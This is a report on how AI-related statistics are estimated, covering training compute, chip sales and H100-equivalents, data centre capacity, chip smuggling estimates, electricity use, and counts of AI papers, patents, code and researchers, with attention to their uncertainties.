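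Some estimates depend on others, so an error in one can carry over to another. Inflection AI said that its Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵, which Inflection AI had reported for the earlier Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 performs better. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is also based partly on its estimate for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

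### What the unit hides

Even an exact FLOP count omits details of the computation, including its numerical precision. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes less work than one on 32-bit numbers, but Epoch AI counts each as one FLOP. For some older models, it also counts operations on whole numbers. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can perform more FLOP on the same machines in the same time. Part of the growth in training compute over the years comes from this change, so each operation may not contribute as much as before.

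A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the operation count should include only the parameters that are active for a given token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, putting the total into the short formula gives a result 15 times too high. Many developers publish both numbers, but when only the total is known, the formula gives only an upper limit.

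After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and developers score the attempts and adjust its parameters to favour the better ones. The short formula leaves out this compute if the token count covers only the pretraining data. The omission made little difference before reasoning models appeared in late 2024, because until then pretraining took about 100 times as much compute as everything after it, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning has since become a much bigger part of training, and developers seldom publish how many tokens their models generate during it.

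The compute per token also differs. Generating an attempt requires only a forward pass, which takes two FLOP per parameter per token, while learning from that attempt takes another six. If the developers discard most attempts, generation can use most of the compute. Generating text one token at a time also tends to keep chips less busy than pretraining does, so the usual utilization figure of 30% to 50% may be too high for a hardware estimate of this phase.

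It isn't clear how much of this work belongs in the main compute figure. According to its documentation, Epoch AI records compute for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already trained model, in a separate column and relies on developers' descriptions to decide what counts as fine-tuning. But the field description that Our World in Data reproduces from Epoch AI defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. The choice barely changes the figure for older models but might change it a lot for a reasoning model.

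When a model trains on synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, most of the computation can go uncounted. Suppose a large model writes the text used to train a model one tenth its size. Generating each token takes two FLOP per parameter of the large model, or 20 per parameter of the small one. Training the small model on that token takes another six per parameter. Generating the text therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the total computation, but it does not appear in the small model's record. Epoch AI includes the compute of a pretrained base model when a developer builds on one, but its estimation rules do not provide for adding the compute used to generate synthetic text.

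### The missing half

About half of the 1,102 notable models in the copy of the database that Our World in Data used in early December 2026 have no training compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at Our World in Data, reports that no model on a timeline of leading models has a training compute figure from its own company, and that almost all of those from the past year lack even a rough outside estimate.

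In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. According to its notes, only the figure for Inflection-2 came directly from the developer. Eight of the models, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no compute figure. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and because their developers had enough chips. It could not tell whether another 22 models belonged on the list.

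Epoch AI's explorer plots only models for which it has a value. The seven models with the highest values all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic is probably absent from that group more because numbers are missing than because its training runs were small.

GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports a post by Nvidia's chief executive and a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the model's training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI training. One sentence in the article mistakenly refers to server racks instead of GPUs. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so a curator who took that sentence literally would get a result 72 times too high.

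The chip count alone leaves a wide range of possible totals. Nvidia rates these chips at roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. A 30-day run on 100,000 of them, in 16-bit format at 30% utilisation, would use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 150-day run on the same number of chips, in 8-bit format at 50% utilisation, would use about 3 × 10²⁷, some 17 times more. The estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ is one of many that would fit within this range.

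Operation counting would need the number of training tokens and the number of active parameters. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company wrote for European regulation, covers the types and quantities of training data. That could help estimate the tokens but not the parameters. The summary also states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so the estimate would not have to include a base model's compute.

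### What this does to the growth rate

Our World in Data puts the growth in training compute for notable models at roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. That figure is fairly reliable for the period as a whole, because the total increase over 16 years is about ten-billion-fold, much larger than the uncertainty in even the widest confidence grade. If today's top models really used ten times as much compute as the recorded ones suggest, growth measured from the first year to the last would be about 5.0-fold a year.

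Over a short period, an error of that size greatly distorts measured growth. If true growth were 4.3-fold a year and the recorded figure after two years were ten times too low, measured growth would be only about 1.4-fold a year. The long-run rate therefore gives little indication of whether growth has recently sped up or slowed down.

The estimate for Astra is only about twice the 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI gave for Grok 3, which xAI released 19 months earlier. Growth of 4.3-fold a year would have produced a tenfold rise over that period. As with Grok 4, unrecorded runs may explain the shortfall, but growth in the compute used for the largest runs may also have slowed for a while. Transformer reports that each GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI judged that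 GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Leading models without a compute estimate therefore did not necessarily set compute records, and the direction of the bias is uncertain.

The fivefold yearly growth for frontier language models has the same limits. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the same rate and a total rise of about 10,000-fold since 2020 among the top five models. The confidence interval around the rate does not account for models without compute figures. These missing figures have also made forecasts hard to check. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, counting only models whose compute it could estimate. If the count falls short, it will be unclear whether companies trained fewer large models or only disclosed less about them.

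### Compute or better methods

The missing figures are a bigger problem for explaining why models improve. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argue for publishing compute figures partly for this reason. If progress comes mainly from more compute, chip factories, power plants and electricity grids will limit its speed. Those limits matter much less if progress comes mainly from better ways of designing and training models, and governments could then have little time to react.

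Researchers often separate the two by asking how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model. If the answer is ten times what the previous model used, and the new model actually used twice as much, then better methods account for the remaining factor of five:

gain from methods = total gain / growth in compute

Any error in the compute figures causes an error in the estimated gain from methods. In this example, that gain would disappear if the new model had actually used ten times as much compute as its predecessor. Because the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of 31, we can't tell from this calculation whether the improvement came from a breakthrough in training or from more compute.

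How much of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5 came from better methods depends on which compute is counted. GPT-5's final training run was smaller, but Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop it once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Some of the apparent gain from better methods may therefore come from the compute used to find them. Epoch AI's estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use could help to measure this, but they don't show how much went into any one model. Benchmark-based estimates can't fill the gap because they rely on an assumption about how much performance a developer gets from each FLOP, which is what needs to be measured.

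## Tracking chips, data centres and electricity

AI companies can keep a model's training compute secret, but it is harder to hide how many chips they buy. Most AI chips come from a few publicly traded companies that must publish their revenue every quarter. Outsiders can use that revenue to estimate how many chips were sold, then compare the estimate with satellite images, customs records and electricity use.

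### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of the chips the main designers have sold or delivered since 2022. Its Nvidia figures are the most reliable. Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports for computing hardware, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest between chip models using managers' remarks to investors, and divides each share by an average price to estimate how many chips were sold.

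Take Blackwell, the generation of chips that Nvidia began shipping in late 2024. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter from November 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI puts the average price between $33,000 and $42,000, so a middle value is about $37,000:

$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips

Two of the three months fell in 2024, which makes 198,000 chips for the end of that year. Epoch AI's table has 201,000.

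Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean much, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second and a Blackwell chip in its usual server at 5,000 trillion:

297,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 750,000 H100e

The uncertainty about price alone puts the result anywhere from 660,000 to 840,000.

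Outsiders have had one good chance to check the method against Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 6 million Blackwells, not counting China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it was about 15% too low for Blackwell.

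Counting Google's TPU chips takes more steps because Google gets them from Broadcom and doesn't publish how many. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year, and its managers said that custom chips made up 65% to 70% of that. Epoch AI subtracts Meta's spending from the custom chip revenue and attributes $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google. It then estimates the price of each TPU from what it costs to make and Broadcom's profit margin, which it places between 50% and 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at the lower margin and about $2,860 at the higher one, so this assumption can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%.

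The estimates for Amazon and Huawei are less reliable. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. The difference is equivalent to about 740,000 H100e, or roughly 4% of the world total in Epoch AI's January table, so this large error for one company changed the total only slightly. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on analysts, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. In its notes, Epoch AI describes its own intervals for Huawei as "relatively unprincipled".

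### How much there is

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first total, more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Stanford HAI reported 17.1 million in the 2026 AI Index, and in May 2026 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the amount sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. Much of the increase probably reflects later sales data. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips and quarters run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times the estimate. Random errors partly cancel when the estimates are added together, but a wrong assumption about Nvidia's prices would affect most of the total.

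Not all of these chips were running, because Epoch AI counts a chip when the buyer receives it and installation takes time. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, but the stock is growing so fast that old chips make up little of it.

Companies also don't always use the chips they own. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but roughly half of its capacity went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of Google's own models. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Because that capacity is counted under xAI when measuring ownership but under Anthropic when measuring use, Epoch AI keeps separate series for chips sold, owned and used.

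### Doubling every seven months, or every nine

Epoch AI has published growth rates for two measures of computing capacity. It found that the world's total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that new capacity, meaning the chips sold in each quarter, has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

It would be natural to conclude that the first rate measures a stock and the second a flow. But Epoch AI fitted the 3.3-fold trend to quarterly sales as well, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and then presented it as the growth of total capacity. The two rates differ mainly because they cover different years. The January table contains both of them:

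- From the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, quarterly additions rose from 71,000 to 3.9 million H100e. That is 55-fold in three and a quarter years, or 3.4-fold a year.
- From the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, they rose 5.9-fold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT.
- From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, they rose from 0.92 million to 3.9 million, or 2.6-fold a year.

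The longer average is higher because it includes the rapid growth of 2023. Wider coverage also explains part of the rise, since the data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Additions rose by 73% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, but by 30% for Nvidia and Google alone. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate minimal because the other companies made less than 10% of chips then, but its table shows them accounting for about 25% of that quarter's H100e.

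Stock and flow grow at different rates, though the gap has been closing. The first three rows below are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly figures. The 2025 row uses Epoch's estimate that additions grew 2.7-fold that year, and the 2026 row uses an assumed growth of 2.5-fold.

| Year | Added (million H100e) | Growth of additions | Total at year's end (million H100e) | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
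| 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.28 | – |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 4.6× | 1.57 | 5.6× |
| 2024 | 5.31 | 4.1× | 6.88 | 4.4× |
| 2025 | 14 | 2.7× | 21 | 3.1× |
| 2026, if 2.5× | 36 | 2.5× | 57 | 2.7× |

The total grows faster than the additions because each year's additions are large compared with the existing total. If additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would eventually grow at the same rate. The table leaves out chips sold before 2022, so it overstates the total's growth in 2023.

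The choice of growth rate greatly affects forecasts. Over three years, 3.3-fold growth a year multiplies capacity by 36, while 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by about 16. The recent rate is the better guide, but it may still be too high or too low. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not brought in revenue by the end of July 2026. Other evidence suggests the rate could be too low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs totalling 2 million H100e in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, slightly more than all the companies in the January table together added in the last quarter of 2024.

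Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024. This third series is easy to confuse with the other two, but it describes only the largest site in the world and could keep growing at the same rate even if total sales fell.

### Looking at the buildings

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to find where chips went, which sales figures don't show. A permit may give the size of a site's generators, while images show buildings, electrical equipment and cooling units. The cooling units help show how much power the computers draw, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that has to be removed.

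Estimating a data centre's computing capacity from its power requires knowing which chips it contains. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to about 100,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The power needed for each H100e therefore fell from about 2,000 watts to 1,100 as newer chips came into use. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 capacity would give 950,000 H100e, little more than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

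Site estimates generally have an 80% interval of 1.5 times in either direction, and work best as a minimum for a company's fleet. Using satellite data and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that two Amazon sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, well below the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed. Estimating the whole fleet was harder, because Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at the two sites and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. A later version of this calculation gave 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

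In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. An older collection, introduced in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered more than 500 systems but only 10% to 20% of the total. A few very large sites now account for more compute than hundreds of small ones. Coverage is probably worst in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

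This concentration also makes the number of data centres in a country a poor measure of its AI computing power. Stanford HAI gives 5,427 for the United States, more than ten times as many as any other country, under a heading about leadership in "AI data centers". But this count includes data centres of every kind, most of which store files, run websites or handle company records. Others have since used the number to explain AI trends. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* describes a study by the insurer Allianz Trade, which found that US purchases of advanced AI-related products had tripled since 2023 and linked this to the country's dominance in AI services and its 5,427 data centres. The United States does lead in AI hardware, but chip estimates are much better evidence of that.

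### Which country has the chips

Epoch AI estimates each country's share of compute from customs records and domestic production figures. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Customs records give only a rough picture of where AI chips go. Countries classify goods by shared product codes, and these codes group AI chips with ordinary processors and computers, according to World Trade Atlas, a website about trade data. Analysts have to infer which shipments contain AI hardware, for example from their value, route and timing. A server may also cross several borders before anyone installs it, so adding up every country's imports could count it more than once.

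Smuggling makes the records even less reliable, but it can also leave traces in them, because the same shipment should appear as an export in one country and an import in another. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the gap, since smugglers have more reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials than to hide the goods from Chinese ones. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, so the data do not prove smuggling. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company ownership records, and concluded that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, partly through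 purchases by universities.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s (H100e). One of the largest cases is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI lowers the total for allegations that may be false and raises it for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one probably sells, which gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

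The interval is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of it, with a middle value of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Smuggling hardly affects the world total, because Nvidia records the sale wherever the chip ends up, but it greatly affects China's share. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports or its own production. Adding the low and high ends of the interval for smuggled chips gives 1.5 million and 2.8 million, or 7% and 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide. At the high end, more than half of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

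Even complete data on where chips are located would not show who uses them. Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, which US export rules generally allowed when Epoch AI made its estimate in April 2026. Those chips are counted in the country where they are located, so China's share of the hardware understates the computing power its developers can use.

### When operations per second mislead

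H100-equivalents measure how fast chips can calculate, so they suit training better than running a finished model. To write each new token, a model's chips must read its parameters from memory, and large models also need many chips to exchange data. Faster memory can therefore speed up the work even if the chip's rated calculating speed stays the same. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, but Epoch AI's table counts each chip as one H100-equivalent.

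Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to deal with this. Inference means running a trained model, and the index compares chips by their memory and communication as well as their speed. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year on this measure, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Someone who used H100e to judge how many agents the world could run would miss a large part of the growth. Unlike a chip's rated speed, which stays the same, the index depends on assumptions about typical work, because the best chip varies with the model and the task. Those assumptions will have to change as the work does.

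### Electricity and water

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the energy news site Enlit World. Few countries collect meter readings for data centres as a group, so the IEA estimates their electricity use from data on equipment. In the model behind its report *Energy and AI* (2025), it uses shipments to estimate the number of servers in service, multiplies that number by their typical power draw, and adds storage and network equipment. It then scales up the result to account for cooling and other overheads. If the equipment used 350 TWh, for example, the total would be 455 TWh with overheads of 30% and 525 TWh with overheads of 50%.

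The IEA separates AI from other computing by distinguishing servers with GPUs or similar chips, which it calls accelerated servers, from ordinary ones. This is a reasonable approximation, but some accelerated servers run scientific simulations or graphics, and some AI runs on ordinary processors.

Chip sales offer a rough independent check. The chips in Epoch AI's January table had a combined rated power of 5.4 GW at the end of 2024 and 11.8 GW by late 2025, an average of 8.6 GW. Epoch AI says a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the maximum draw would be about 17 GW. If actual use averages three quarters of the maximum, as Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, AI chips would have used about 113 TWh over the year, or 23% of the IEA's total. The true figure may be lower because some of the chips were not yet installed.

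The estimate also depends on the multiplier for overhead. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 GW, which matches 11.8 GW multiplied by 2.5 instead of two. With that multiplier, the estimate for 2025 rises to 141 TWh, or 29% of the total. Capacity is also easy to confuse with consumption. Running 29.6 GW at full power for a year would use 259 TWh, about twice the estimate from either multiplier. The estimates are lower because the sites did not have that capacity all year and do not run at their maximum.

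Water figures require a further conversion, which is where the 2026 AI Index made its tenfold error about GPT-4o. Even the corrected figure, enough drinking water for 1.2 million people, depends on how much each person is assumed to drink. Using the Index's upper estimate of water use, each person would get 3.7 litres a day, which is generous but sensible. At two litres a day, the same water would be enough for 2.2 million people.

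The April version of the 2026 AI Index and the corrected version have the same title and year. A writer who takes the original figure of 12 million from an old copy can cite the report correctly, but readers who check the current version will find a tenth of that number. Giving the volume in litres and the date of the version would let readers see which figure is wrong.

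## Counting papers, patents, code and researchers

Research papers are a much larger record of AI than lists of models. The organisations that count papers rely on software to decide which ones are about AI, because a quarter of a million papers a year is too many to read.

### How software picks out AI papers

Stanford HAI takes its papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue with more than 260 million research publications. OpenAlex assigns each paper to a field, and Stanford HAI keeps only those in computer science. It then applies the CSO Classifier, a program that compares a paper's title and abstract with the Computer Science Ontology (CSO), a hierarchy of about 15,000 research topics. Of these, 2,369 belong to AI. Salatino, Osborne and colleagues (2021), in *The CSO Classifier*, describe three stages:

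1. The syntactic module compares every run of one to three words with the names of the topics. It accepts a match if the spelling is at least 94% similar, so "databases" matches "database".
2. The semantic module looks for topics that the authors did not name. It represents each term as a list of numbers, based on 4.65 million computer science papers, so that terms with similar uses have similar lists. For each phrase in the paper, it looks up the ten closest terms and keeps those that are topics. A topic's score is the number of times it turns up multiplied by the number of different phrases that led to it. The module keeps the topics with the highest scores.
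3. The clean-up module merges the two sets of topics, drops very common words such as "language" and "learning", and adds the broader areas to which the topics belong.

Salatino and colleagues demonstrate the program on a paper about identifying people in anonymous social network data. It lists data mining as one of the paper's topics, although the abstract mentions data-mining researchers only as people who receive users' data. A paper that mentions an AI method in passing could likewise be counted as AI research. The pipeline can also miss relevant work. For example, the classifier never processes a study that uses AI to read X-rays if OpenAlex files the study under medicine.

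With this method, Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI papers for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024, average growth of almost 9% a year. By 2024, AI made up 40.9% of all computer science papers. Stanford HAI's chart of topics shows about 196,000 machine learning papers, or 76% of the AI papers. The 37% share that Stanford HAI gives for machine learning is its share of all the topic labels in the chart, since one paper can have several topics.

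### How much the definition matters

The simplest alternative is a keyword search. *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022) reviewed 20 earlier studies of AI papers and found that some used "artificial intelligence" as their only search term. This misses papers that name a specific method, such as random forests, without using the general term.

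Other definitions rely on researchers' own judgement. On arXiv, a site where scientists post papers, often before formal publication, authors label each paper with one or more subfields and volunteer editors check the labels. Analysts can count the papers with AI labels, or use those papers to train a classifier that recognises similar ones elsewhere. However, analysts differ on which labels count as AI. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) uses the labels for artificial intelligence, machine learning, and neural and evolutionary computing. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science* uses the first two and multi-agent systems.

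Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, tested four methods on the same 72.6 million papers from 2010 onwards. They used keywords, a classifier trained on arXiv, the subject categories of Microsoft Academic Graph (the predecessor of OpenAlex), and clusters of papers that cite one another. They counted a whole cluster as AI if most of its papers appeared to be about AI. They also checked how many papers from leading AI conferences each method found.

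| Method | AI papers (millions) | Share with an author in China | Conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.5 | 44% | 50% |
| Subject categories | 2.7 | 41% | 44% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 2.7 | 38% | 81% |
| Citation clusters | 1.7 | 35% | 76% |

Methods can produce similar totals while selecting different papers. The subject categories and the classifier each found 2.7 million papers, but only 56% of them were the same. Together, the four methods selected five million papers, but only 595,000 appeared in all four sets.

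The classifier's lead in the conference test is somewhat inflated, because its training data included many of the same papers. Some of its misses look reasonable, though. One was a study of the online black market Silk Road from a web conference, which few people would call AI research. *An ensemble approach for research article classification* reports a better result from combining several methods. The combination captured around 97% of AI papers, and 92% of its selections were correct. People labelled the test papers by hand, so the result still depends on what they considered AI.

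A paper can also discuss AI without using it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) counts only papers that use AI in their research. It argues against including preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, because they are more common in AI than in other fields. The AI Index includes them, and about 63,000 of its papers for 2024 come from preprint sites.

These choices can change the answer to a political question, such as whether China has overtaken the United States in AI research. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) found that China had done so in the most-cited 1% of AI papers in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI had projected this for 2025. The two teams differed in how they defined AI, assigned papers to countries and handled ties in citation counts. The result also varied by subfield. China moved ahead in computer vision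 in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not in language processing by the end of the data in 2019.

### Breaks and gaps in the record

The AI Index switched to OpenAlex in its 2025 edition. An earlier edition had used a method from the publisher Elsevier that combined keywords with machine learning. Counts from editions before and after the switch are therefore not directly comparable, although the 2026 edition recalculates the series back to 2013 with a single method. OpenAlex also keeps changing. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* lists over 450 million records, compared with the 260 million that Stanford HAI reports, and some of the additions may be older papers.

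The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also counts AI papers from OpenAlex. Its *OpenAlex Methodological note* describes a drop in the catalogue's data for 2024 and attributes it mostly to temporary disruptions and changes in processing. If the same problems affected the AI Index, the 6.3% growth it reported for that year is too low.

The AI Index also covers only papers in English. The number of papers this excludes depends on how a database handles papers in two languages. In Schoeberl and colleagues' keyword results, 26% of AI papers had a title or abstract in Chinese, but only 4% had no title or abstract in English.

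Many AI papers first appear on a preprint site and only later in a journal or at a conference, so information about where they were published often arrives late. According to Stanford HAI, the share of AI papers from conferences fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, but some of the latest papers may still be reclassified as conference papers. Stanford HAI's text puts the journal share at 62.8% for 2024, but its chart shows 124,000 journal papers, or about 48% of the total.

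The largest gap is in data on countries. OpenAlex infers a paper's country from its authors' institutions, and the country is unknown for 39.3% of the 2024 papers in the AI Index. Long historical series have the same weakness. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) found no country for 60% to 64% of papers in all fields from 2000 to 2005.

The papers with a known country are not a random sample. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) found country information for 56% of all papers in OpenAlex but for 70% of those with a link to a later patent. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) warns that gaps in institutional data may also hide more papers from some countries than from others. Combining databases helps fill in missing countries. Schoeberl and colleagues merged six sources, and the country was unknown for only 18% to 22% of their AI papers.

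### Which country gets the credit

Suppose two authors in the United States and one in China write a paper together. Stanford HAI uses full counting, as it does for models, so each country gets one paper. The OECD also publishes fractional counts, which divide a paper equally among its authors, so the United States gets 2/3 of a paper and China gets 1/3. Murdick and colleagues left such papers out of both countries' totals.

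Full counting favours countries whose researchers often co-write papers with researchers in other countries. Suppose country A produces 100 papers alone, while country B produces 60 alone and contributes half the authors on each of another 60. B leads by 120 to 100 under full counting, but A leads by 100 to 90 under fractional counting.

The rule for crediting joint papers has little effect on the total output of the United States and China, because joint papers made up only 4% of the AI papers that Murdick and colleagues studied. It matters much more for the most-cited papers, where collaboration is common. In Stanford HAI's list of the top 100 papers of 2024, the ten leading countries and territories receive a total of 155 credits. The United States has 46 and China has 41, so fractional counting could reverse their order.

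Papers with no known country have a larger effect on national totals. Stanford HAI gives China 17.8% of AI papers for 2024. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives 33.1%, based on the OECD's fractional counts. Much of the difference arises because Stanford HAI includes papers with no known country in the total. Without them, China's share rises to 29% and the American share rises from 7.3% to 12%. China is well ahead by either calculation. But the three-percentage-point fall that Stanford HAI reports for the United States in 2024 may not be real, since the share of papers with no known country jumped that year.

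### Patents

Stanford HAI finds AI patents in PATSTAT Global, a European Patent Office database, by searching for AI terms and AI-related classification codes. It counts each invention once, even if several countries grant a patent for it. The total rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024.

These figures are for granted patents. Patent offices can take years to examine an application, so the 2024 grants mostly reflect older inventions. The total also depends on how quickly and strictly each office works. Applications would give an earlier signal, but they include many that offices later reject.

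Stanford HAI assigns a patent to the authority that first granted it, so an American company's patent counts as Chinese if China granted it first. China's 74% share therefore reflects where patents were first granted, which may differ from where the inventors work. The text of Stanford HAI's chapter gives 15,290 US patents, but its chart gives 15,920. The chart's figure fits the stated US share of 12.1%, so the text probably has two digits swapped.

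### Code and downloads

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, classes a project as AI if it has certain labels or keywords or relies on certain software libraries. One of these libraries is SciPy, a general tool for scientific calculation, so some of the projects it counts probably have nothing to do with AI. The count reached 5.6 million in 2025, but fewer than 4% of the projects had at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like. Stanford HAI warns that the data understate China's share because many Chinese developers use other sites, such as Gitee. It now locates Chinese users by what they write in their profiles instead of their internet addresses, which makes comparisons with earlier editions unreliable.

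On Hugging Face, downloads are a better measure of interest in a model than uploads, but raw totals include a lot of automatic activity. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used the company's internal records to build a cleaner weekly series. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

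Old models still ranked too high, because some software downloads them repeatedly without anyone using them. For example, automated tests of vLLM, a program for running models, regularly download OPT-125M. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. This removes much of the automatic traffic, but it also removes real use of older models.

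The ranking of countries depends on the period chosen. Over the whole series, American developers had 27.5% of downloads and Chinese developers 6.3%. Among models from the year to August 2025, Chinese developers led with 17.1%, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Analysts must also decide whether to credit the developer who adapted a model or the one who made the original.

Stanford HAI uses a smaller version of this dataset, which contains each week's 200 most popular models and covers 49.6% of downloads. The records begin in June 2020, but the AI Index gives the start as March 2020 in one place and March 2022 in another.

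### Researchers

The data firm Zeki tracks 658,000 people in 21 countries who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models. Stanford HAI uses these data to study where AI researchers live and where they move. It says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Zeki's data can't establish this because they exclude China.

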